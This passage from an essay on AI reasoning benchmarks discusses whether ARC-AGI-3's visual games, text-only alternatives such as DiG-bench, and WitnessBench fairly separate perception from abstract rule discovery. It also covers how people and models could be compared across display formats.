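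Perception and reasoning are hard to separate in many ARC puzzles, because seeing that a shape is symmetrical, or that a line continues behind a block, is most of the solution. A written description that mentions the symmetry therefore includes part of the solution, while leaving it out may remove the easiest way to notice it.

The result can also support the opposite side, because if purely visual processing can solve more than half of a test of abstract reasoning, the test may measure less abstraction than its name suggests. A network that produces the right grid doesn't state a rule, and nobody knows whether it has formed a concept that would carry over to a different kind of task. An early attempt at ARC-AGI-3 raises the same worry. StochasticGoose, which won the 2025 preview competition, used a small vision network to predict which actions would change the frame. It scored 12.58% on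 the hidden preview games, well above what language models scored on the full benchmark at launch. The foundation describes StochasticGoose's method as an informed search that relied on coming across a winning combination by chance.

People who want to test conceptual abstraction can argue that games can be hard even without images. Battleday and colleagues note that Opus 5 scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in Prime Agent but lost most of the 20 hardest DiG-bench games. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the DiG-bench team chose those 20 games because models found them hard, while ARC Prize deliberately made its public games easier. But it does show that a system can handle ARC-AGI-3's visual games and still fail to discover rules in a single line of text.

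Part of the dispute comes from using "spatial" for two different abilities. Suppose a door opens only when a key lies inside a closed loop of wall. A player has to find where the key and the walls are, then work out whether the loop encloses the key. A list of coordinates gives the player the positions, but the player still has to work out the enclosure. A single string usually can't express enclosure except through something like brackets, which turn it into a different idea.

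A tester who objects only that models misread boards can therefore keep the spatial rules and tell the model which objects are on the board, as WitnessBench does. A tester who also removes the layout must argue that reasoning about space is not part of the discovery being tested. That argument is reasonable for a tool that will look for patterns in tables or code, but much weaker for one that will control a robot or study molecules, whose behaviour depends on their shape.

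Neither text nor pictures allow a neutral comparison between people and models. If both get the same string, people can't see the scene, which is an ability they rely on when they explore something new. If people get a picture and models get a list of numbers, people can use their strongest sense while models have to reconstruct the scene. Testers could run people and models on both versions of the same game and report all four results, which would show how much of any human advantage depends on the display.

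ARC Prize's plans may make the argument about ARC-AGI-3 less important. Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas rather than applying known ones. That is closer to what Battleday and colleagues say they want to measure. If the new tasks are visual, their designers will again have to show that a failing model lacked the idea and didn't just misread the board.
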